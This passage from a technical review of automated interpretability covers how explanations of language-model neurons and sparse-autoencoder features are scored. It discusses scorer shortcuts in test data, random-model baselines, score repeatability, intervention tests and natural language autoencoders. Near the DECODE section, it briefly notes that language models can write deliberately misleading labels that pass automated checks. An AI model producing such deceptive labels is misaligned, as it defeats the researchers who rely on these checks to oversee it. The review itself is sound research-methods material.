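| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Check whether the ninth token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
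| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | Predict activity throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. By default, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline marks the same position in every non-activating text, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

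### Whether scorers use these cues

These rules show what a scorer could do with the test data, but language models may not do it. GPT-4, for example, never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts. Chen therefore looked for signs that Neuronpedia's scorers had relied on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked. It may have used the position, although these texts may also be harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was under four points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to count marks.

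Chen also rebuilt the texts so that non-activating ones had the same pattern of marks as activating ones. Both rules' scores fell to chance (0.494 and 0.499), but Llama's score of 0.861 changed by only 0.001. In the earlier tests by Paulo and colleagues, the same Llama model scored 0.51 with randomly assigned explanations. These results suggest that Llama was using the explanations.

The cues are probably a bigger problem for scorers that learn from such data. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's texts, and it reached a simulation score of 0.526 on new features. An identical scorer trained without explanations reached 0.438, 83% as much. This is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuned scorers in general, including the one Choi and colleagues used to pick the best of many candidate explanations.

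To test a scorer without the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token texts from web pages at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its simulation score over 49 features averaged 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

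Chen proposes a reporting rule based on this control. Let S be the best score that any rule achieves on the same test data using only how the data was built. A score then counts as evidence about an explanation e only if

score(e) > S and score(ẽ) ≤ S,

where ẽ is a shuffled explanation. On the new texts, the best fixed position scores 0.015, so Jev's 0.331 and 0.013 satisfy both conditions. Neuronpedia's stored scores fail, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. But failing doesn't mean that the explanations are bad. With the same explanations, Llama scores about 0.86 whether or not the texts contain the cue, and it falls short of S only when they do. The rule tests whether a score can serve as evidence, and better test data can turn a failure into a pass.

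Researchers often use scores only to rank features or SAEs, and a cue that raises all scores equally would not affect the ranking. Chen ranked the 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts and again by its scores on the new texts. The rank correlation was 0.732. Scores on Neuronpedia's texts correlated less strongly, at 0.512, with how well the ninth-token rule did on each feature. By a criterion Chen had registered in advance, this did not show that the cue harms rankings. But when Chen added a cue to the new texts, scores rose and the ranking hardly changed, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a real reordering.

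Chen also rescored two SAEs of different sizes on Gemma 2 9B, for which Paulo and colleagues had reported that the larger one scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing. Removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. But Chen's rerun had not reproduced the original gap, so this is weak evidence about whether the published order is right. Chen concludes that the results don't show published orderings to be wrong, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

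### Random models and random directions

Even when a scorer uses the explanation properly, a high score may belong to a feature that reveals nothing about what the subject model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

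- one with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the original weights
- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training began

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token it read, so a word had a different embedding each time it occurred. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

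The features in the random models suggest why. One was active on "tasks", another on "small", and another on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Anderson". A random network still starts from the same embedding each time a word occurs, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. An explanation that says the first feature responds to "tasks" is correct and should get a high score, but that score doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

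Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random models, because most of their features depended on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. An average score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

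According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers considered the result valid but thought the explanation pipeline was partly responsible. A pipeline of this kind gives full credit for single-word features, which are the easiest to explain. That is a more likely reason than cues in the marks, which are unlikely to be the main one because the control went through the same pipeline and scored near chance.

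In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their main baseline, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value throughout training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 random directions starts that close to a given meaningful direction. GPT-4o mini then explained 200 features and classified 100 texts for each. Its accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one.

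This result is less damaging to explanation scores than it sounds, because the baseline restricted only the decoder, which holds the features' directions. An explanation score depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder could still learn that. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Explanation scores therefore drop when activation patterns are random, but they barely depend on whether a feature's direction has a role in the subject model. This matters to anyone who relies on a feature's label when choosing it to steer a model.

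The restricted SAE also came close to the fully trained SAE on tests that don't involve explanations, such as using a single feature to detect a concept (0.66 compared with 0.72). But the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 concept detection comparisons across baselines, models and layers.

### Repeating the measurement

Van der Ben and colleagues studied how much a feature's score changes when researchers repeat the procedure with different settings. They used SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They changed one thing at a time: the random draw of activating texts, the corpus, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), or the wording of the explanation. Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

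They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)),

where σ²(between) is the variance due to stable differences between features, and σ²(within) is the variance of the same feature's score from one repetition to the next. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. An ICC of 0 means that the differences between features are indistinguishable from noise, and estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

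| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first row is the most worrying, because a new random sample from the same corpus should not change which features are easy to explain. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random lists would. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed. Low values for the corpus are less clearly a fault, since a feature may be easier to explain on computer code than on encyclopedia articles. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both collections of general web text.

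The type of SAE affected scores much less than these settings did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The largest share for the type of SAE was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

Averages over many features vary less. On Pythia, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. That range is still about as large as the 0.03 gap between the two Gemma SAEs that Chen rescored. A researcher who compares two SAEs using one corpus and one draw could easily mistake a gap of this size for a real difference between them.

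Not all explanation scores are this noisy. In Chen's study, each feature kept the same explanation, and split-half checks suggested that the rankings were fairly repeatable, with a ceiling of about 0.9 on their correlations. So the near-zero values may partly reflect van der Ben and colleagues' settings, which included only one layer per model. Repeatability is also a limited test because, as Chen points out, a cue present under every setting adds no variance, so a study of variance can't detect it.

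Noise also affects SAE evaluations more widely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures failed several checks badly enough that Chanin advises against using them at all.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Some scores barely change when an explanation gets much worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose two sanity checks for this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Both start with a list of the inputs that an explanation covers. One removes a random half of them, as if the explanation were too narrow, and the other adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the explanation were too broad. A useful score should drop clearly in both cases, but they found that many common ones don't.

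A calculation shows which measures have this problem. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts and has three possible explanations. The first covers exactly those 100 texts, the second covers them and 100 others, and the third covers only 50 of them. Precision is the share of covered texts that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that the explanation covers.

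| Measure | Exact | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall does not fall when the explanation is too broad, and balanced accuracy barely falls, because the 100 texts wrongly covered are only 0.1% of the 99,900 that do not activate the feature. Precision does not fall when the explanation is too narrow. The F1 score and the correlation fall in both cases.

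This directly affects detection, which is usually scored by balanced accuracy. With 100 random non-activating texts per feature, a typical test would include none of the texts that the broad explanation wrongly covers. Detection catches explanations that fit almost any text, such as the one about linking verbs that scored 0.43, but it can easily miss one that is twice as broad as it should be. Correlation has the same weakness when researchers compute it on a few top excerpts and a few random ones, because the sample contains almost none of the texts that would expose the error.

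Errors of this size are realistic. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily, such as two features that each activate on a different haphazard selection of mathematical terms. The explanation "mathematical terms" would then cover about twice as many texts as activate either feature, but it could still score almost perfectly on detection for both. Someone would notice the fault only by comparing the two features or testing each explanation on texts that activate the other feature.

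### Units with known answers

For a real feature, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers also test their methods on artificial units. FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), consists of functions that resemble parts of neural networks and come with correct descriptions. An explainer can try inputs, observe the outputs and write a description, which researchers can then check against the correct one. Schwettmann and colleagues found that a language model that ran its own experiments could often work out a function's general behaviour but tended to miss local details, such as an exception for a small range of inputs. Scores on ordinary text would rarely reveal such an omission, because few texts would trigger the exception.

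CoSy, by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), scores explanations of units in image networks. An image generator produces pictures from the explanation, and the score depends on how much more strongly the unit responds to them than to control pictures. Researchers can check this method on a classifier's output units, because the correct explanation of each one is its class name, such as "goldfish". The method tests whether the things an explanation names activate the unit, but not whether the explanation leaves anything out. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it, so "poodles" can get a high score.

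Tests like these can show that a method fails on easy cases, or that a score rewards a description known to be wrong, but they can't show that success will carry over to real units. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, one type, called TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%. On activations from a real language model, TopK had no such advantage, since versions with randomised parts did about as well as the fully trained one. The artificial data had exposed a real weakness in the other three types, but it was a poor guide to which type to use.

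### What a scoring protocol needs

The requirements for a protocol depend on the claim. To show that an explanation fits a feature, researchers need test texts whose format doesn't reveal whether they activate the feature. They should cut the texts at random positions and use the same pattern of marks in activating and non-activating texts. The explanation has to score higher on these texts than both a shuffled explanation and the best rule that ignores explanations. Some of the non-activating texts should be close to the explanation's subject, and the activating texts should include both weak and strong activations.

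Researchers also need to repeat a comparison with several random draws of texts, and preferably more than one corpus, to show that one SAE or explainer is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a measure with caution if its ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features from different draws overlap by less than twice the amount expected by chance. They also ask papers to state the corpus, how the activating examples were chosen, the number of draws and the exact explainer.

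A claim that features reflect what the subject model has learned also needs a comparison with SAEs trained on a version of that model with random weights. If the claim is about the features' directions, it also needs a comparison with SAEs that have some parts frozen during training. Showing that the subject model uses a feature requires intervening on the model itself, which none of these baselines do.

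The extra cost is manageable. Scoring real and shuffled explanations on three draws takes six times as much computation as scoring once. Paulo and colleagues estimate that running detection on 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588, so the total with these controls would be about $3,500, slightly less than one run of the cheaper form of simulation. Researchers who only want to check that their pipeline works could run the controls on a few hundred features for a few dollars.

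## When an explanation fits the examples but misses what the unit does

An explanation can be wrong even when the test data has none of the faults described above. It may fit the texts the explainer received but fail on others. It may also correctly describe what activates a unit but give a false idea of how the unit affects the output.

### Labels that depend on the example texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a text collection with the highest activations and looked for a common pattern. For neuron 221, the pattern depended on the collection. Its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in a collection from the website Quora. In passages from Wikipedia, they were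 about events on a particular date, and in novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had only one of these collections could have confidently written a label that failed on the other two.

This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators, who didn't know which lists held top sentences and which held random ones, both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the random lists. Across four collections of sentences, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Lists for random directions in activation space had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as lists for neurons. So a coherent list of top examples is not evidence that a neuron stands for anything.

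Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Each collection covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from, so the top sentences in different collections had little in common to begin with.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song has a high activation on some neuron, other questions about songs probably do too, whatever the neuron responds to in general.
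- People see patterns that aren't there. Some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per list as others.

Some patterns were real. For 1.9% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell as activation increased, and did so in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The study covers one summary activation per sentence in one model, so the figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to token-level features in newer models. The advice to check a label on more than one collection still applies.

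In the extreme case, no text in the collection activates a feature, and researchers call the feature dead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, report that up to 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma 2 were dead according to Neuronpedia's records. They sampled 1,850 dead features and wrote prompts using the tokens that each feature's direction makes more or less likely. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. In nearly three quarters of the successes, the prompt was just the marker that opens a text, followed by a single token. The features that activated were wrongly labelled dead, though they may still do little in ordinary use, since such prompts are hardly normal text.

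### Testing for false positives and misses

In 2023, two tests of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons gave discouraging results. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues first tested whether a neuron is active on all the texts its explanation covers, and only on those. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and tested a random 300 of them. OpenAI had reported about a thousand such neurons.

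The researchers tested for false positives by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. A sentence that left the neuron inactive counted as a false positive. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

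The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. About a third of the activations they predicted did not occur, and they missed half of the activations that did. Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, so the real ones contained information. But F1 had a −0.1 correlation with the simulation score. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1 on simulation, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Even so, choosing the explanations with the best simulation scores within this group would not have improved F1.

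Many of the errors are hard to predict from the explanation. A neuron with the explanation "reflexive pronouns" was active on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. A neuron for the word "most" was active in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". In its appendix, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also lists cases where a neuron was active on the opposite of what its explanation covered. One explanation fitted phrases such as "a negligible impact" and "a minor turning point", but the neuron was also active on "a drastic impact" and "a major turning point". The simulation score missed such errors because it uses only a few top-activating and random excerpts, which rarely include the texts that would expose them.

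Vague wording makes some explanations hard to test. One of GPT-4's was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough and suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better. Such a notation would remove the ambiguity, but people would need training to understand the explanations.

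### Testing whether the unit carries the concept

Their other test was an intervention, a form of activation patching. While the model completes a prompt such as "The year after 2001 is", the researchers replace a neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "The year after 2003 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2002 to 2004.

A made-up neuron has the explanation "years from 2000 to 2003". In the observational test, the neuron is active in 19 of 20 sentences that mention one of these years, and 18 of 20 activating passages from the corpus mention one. The explanation therefore has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.90 and a high F1 score of 0.92. The table shows what happens when researchers intervene on the prompt about 2001.

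| Source of the neuron's activation | Activation at the year | Answer if the neuron carries the concept | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, unchanged | 5.8 | 2002 | 2002 |
| "The year after 2003 is" | 6.1 | 2004 | 2002 |
| "The year after college is" | 0 | No longer 2002 | 2002 |

The swap with 2003 doesn't change the answer because the neuron's activation is almost the same for both years, so the model can't use it to tell them apart. This result alone doesn't refute the label, which could mean only that the neuron detects a year from this period. The swap with "college" tests this weaker claim by removing the signal, and the answer still doesn't change. Other neurons may carry the same signal, or later layers may not use this neuron for this task. Either way, the label would be a poor guide for someone who wanted to edit how the model handles years.

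A single neuron rarely determines an answer, so Huang and colleagues intervened on groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of the explanations. For these concepts they designed tasks that depend on them, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or group of layers, starting with those whose explanations best matched the concept, and measured the share of prompts for which the answer changed as expected.

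Swapping neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as swapping neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the explanations did better than chance. Neurons chosen by a simple statistic, how specifically they were active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts, had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this statistic accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layer carried the concepts, and activations were enough to find the neurons involved, although this statistic had the advantage of using the test prompts. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

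These results cover only neurons in a 2019 model and explanations that GPT-4 wrote from a few top-activating excerpts. Later studies tested newer explainers and SAE features, and found that descriptions of what activates a unit had improved more than descriptions of its effects.

### Four ways for a description to fail

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) replace the single score with four, each of which detects a different fault. They use these scores to evaluate descriptions that a language model wrote for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, based on each unit's top-activating examples.

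| Score | What it measures | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than other texts do | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Whether strong activations occur only on texts that contain the concept | 0.61 | 0.69 |
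| Faithfulness | Whether steering with the unit makes the model write about the concept | 0.01 | 0.17 |

To measure faithfulness, the researchers set the unit's activation to various strengths while the model continued random texts, and another model judged how many continuations contained the concept. If R₀ is the share with the unit at zero and R is the highest share at any strength, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

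or zero if no strength increases the share. For example, if steering raises the share from 4% to 20%, faithfulness is 0.16/0.96, or about 0.17, the average for SAE features.

The pattern of scores helps to show what is wrong with a description. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because texts with strong activations did contain the word, but clarity was low because most new sentences about belts did not activate the feature. This description needs only more precise wording. Another feature's description captured its main concept but had low purity because the feature was also active on unrelated things. That description was incomplete, and no single concept would have covered everything that activated the feature.

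Puri and colleagues also scored Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average, and lower purity. Selecting descriptions by simulation score therefore did little to remove those that left out part of a neuron's behaviour.

Better explainers improved the descriptions of inputs but did little for the descriptions of outputs. Clarity for SAE features rose from 0.39 with a very small Llama model to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Faithfulness was 0.10 with the smallest model and between 0.15 and 0.19 with all the others, and adding examples to the prompt made no clear difference to it. A stronger explainer can't recover information about a feature's effects if its examples don't contain that information.

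A correct description can still have low faithfulness. A single neuron may be too weak to change what the model writes about, which probably explains the average of 0.01. The score also ignores reductions, so a neuron that suppresses a concept scores low even if its description is right.

### Descriptions based on the output

A unit's effects can differ from what its inputs suggest, as the city neuron in the first section showed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that makes words about war more likely. Both facts are needed to work out that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

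They propose two ways to describe a feature's effects. The simpler one, vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This lists the tokens that the feature would directly make more or less likely, and an explainer summarises the top and bottom 50. For the city neuron, the comma would be at the top. The other method, token change, raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most, so it also captures effects that pass through later layers.

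Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with descriptions based on top examples. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text by steering the model under study, once with the feature and once with each of two random features. A judge model then picked the set that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

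Descriptions from examples generally did better on the input test. Descriptions from outputs did better on the output test, by an amount that depends on the model. The table gives the pass rates of descriptions for three sets of SAE features, with a margin of error of two to three percentage points.

| Description based on | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input, output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input, output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input, output |
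|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56, 50 | 44, 44 | 40, 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20, 48 | 24, 43 | 6, 38 |
| Token change | 25, 53 | 25, 43 | 6, 37 |
| All three together | 63, 52 | 60, 47 | 50, 37 |

In these models, the output-based methods had little or no advantage on the output test, and for GPT-2's MLP features, every method was close to chance. The clearest gain came from combining the methods on the input test, possibly because a longer list of clues gives the sentence writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature. For Gemma 2, the combination was 6 to 10 points better than the best single method on both tests.

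Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. They judged the two descriptions similar for 41 features. For 23, the descriptions complemented each other, as with a feature that was active on political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and the remaining 13 showed no clear relation. An input description is therefore often a fair guess at a feature's effect, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing features to steer with.

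Output descriptions also take less computation, because they don't require a large collection of example texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that they take a hundredth to a thousandth as much. But vocabulary projection works poorly in early layers, where most effects pass through later parts of the model. Neither method can describe a feature whose effect can't be expressed naturally in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

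### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's weights with the subject model's weights in three places, without using example texts or explainers. Multiplying the encoder's weights for the feature by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate the feature. Multiplying the feature's direction by the output matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes, as in vocabulary projection. Multiplying the same direction by the weights of the attention heads in the next layer shows how the feature could affect which positions those heads take information from.

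In this test, a feature counts as semantic if its top tokens resemble each other in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". When the test was applied to output tokens, an average of 24% of features per layer qualified in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens and those in late layers mostly matched output tokens, so a method that considers only outputs would find almost nothing in the early layers.

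The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Half of the Gemma features would qualify with looser cutoffs, and only a tenth with stricter ones. Features that don't qualify may still be meaningful. A feature for sarcasm, for example, might promote no particular group of words, and the spelling criterion favours variants of one word over broader categories such as cities.

Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation. They removed semantic features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each paired with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same token, and compared the effects. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had predicted that the other feature would affect this token. A fairer measure is the change in the model's whole next-token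 distribution. In every layer they tested, the median change was at least 19 times as large for semantic features.

The weights also identified features that affect attention. Some make a head in the next layer concentrate on a few other features, while others attract attention from many positions. In 88–100% of pairs, ablating such a feature changed the predicted attention more than ablating a matched one. The city neuron from the first section affects attention in one of these ways.

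This account covers only the next layer's attention, and it shows what a feature could do rather than what it does on a given prompt. It also treats each feature in isolation, but the model rescales the whole residual stream before each step by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream. Liu and Deng found a correlation of about 0.90 between rankings with and without a simple version of this rescaling, but they did not compare these rankings with the rescaling in real runs.

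### Faults of the explainer and faults of the dictionary

An explanation may be bad because the explainer missed something, which a better prompt can fix, or because there is nothing coherent to explain, which only a better SAE can fix. DECODE, which Kim and colleagues built, helps people sort features by the source of the problem. The problem is in the explainer if the examples share a pattern that the explanations leave out. Kim and colleagues call this missed syntax if the pattern is on the surface, such as a common prefix, and missed context if it is a topic or tone. The problem is in the SAE if the examples have no common pattern (noisy activation) or if two features divide a concept arbitrarily (incoherent splitting).

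Three experts used DECODE on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 examples and three explanations from different language models. The experts inspected some features themselves, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest.

| Category | Source of the fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
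| Missed syntax | Explainer | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | Explainer | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation | Dictionary | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Dictionary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three sets of results attribute most failures to the dictionary, but the exact shares are uncertain. The experts assigned a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features each, and called just 18–24% of those noisy. The figures of about 45% therefore come mostly from the classifier, although the hand-labelled features were not a random sample. One author later labelled 233 of the features more slowly, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' judgements had an average F1 score across categories of 0.60 to 0.65 against these labels, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The division between missed syntax and missed context is especially unreliable.

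Automatic scores were a poor substitute for this inspection. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only scores and fixed thresholds, 58% of the features with noisy activation, according to the reference labels, were classified as well explained. Researchers have also shown that language models can write deliberately misleading labels that pass automated checks.

Incoherent splitting was rare, and it can be detected only by comparing the features involved. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another feature was active only on "state", where the first was inactive. Ablating the first feature to remove the model's response to this prefix would leave its response to "state" intact.

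This is close to what researchers call feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate on some arbitrary examples of it, where another feature activates instead. SAE training makes this likely because it penalises the number of active features. If the direction for "state" already includes the information that the word begins with "sta", the SAE can rebuild the activation with one feature instead of two. DECODE finds such cases by comparing features with similar directions, so it may miss cases where the directions differ more.

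Some features in the noisy category may have a clear role that their examples don't show. DECODE's experts saw only texts that activate a feature. A feature that promotes one word in many different contexts, or directs attention in the next layer, could look random in such a list. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need their own category. Retraining the SAE would be the wrong remedy for them, and describing their effects might be enough.

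## Models trained to put activations into words

A label describes a unit in general. The label "city names", for example, should fit every text that activates the city neuron from the first section. Someone investigating a model often has a narrower question, such as what the model represents at a particular word in a conversation. An SAE partly answers this, since each feature active at that word has a label. But the labels come from a fixed list and don't show how the features are related. The labels "Amara" and "Lagos" could both appear with no sign that Amara lives in Lagos.

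A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. The activation is usually the whole residual stream at one position, so one description can combine many features. Earlier methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, needed no training. They inserted an activation into a prompt for a copy of the subject model and let the copy complete the text. Training works much better, but it requires a way to measure how good a description is, and nobody has a large set of activations with descriptions known to be correct.

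### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got around this problem by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from the text alone. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English.

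Each activation goes through three steps:

1. The subject model processes a text, and the researchers record its residual stream at one position in a middle or late layer. They rescale this activation to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the subject model, receives a prompt asking for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens.
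3. The reconstructor, a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one under study, receives only these paragraphs. A learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's guess, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original and the guess. The usual summary of the result is the fraction of variance explained:

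FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Training can't start from two unmodified copies of the subject model, because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the lists. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus saw only the text, so its lists are another model's guesses about what the subject model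 might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.28, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the third less likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time on the same descriptions, with the true activations as targets. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

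The final NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each equal gain in FVE required multiplying the number of training steps by roughly the same factor. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA is also slow, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

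### Why a good reconstruction can come from false sentences

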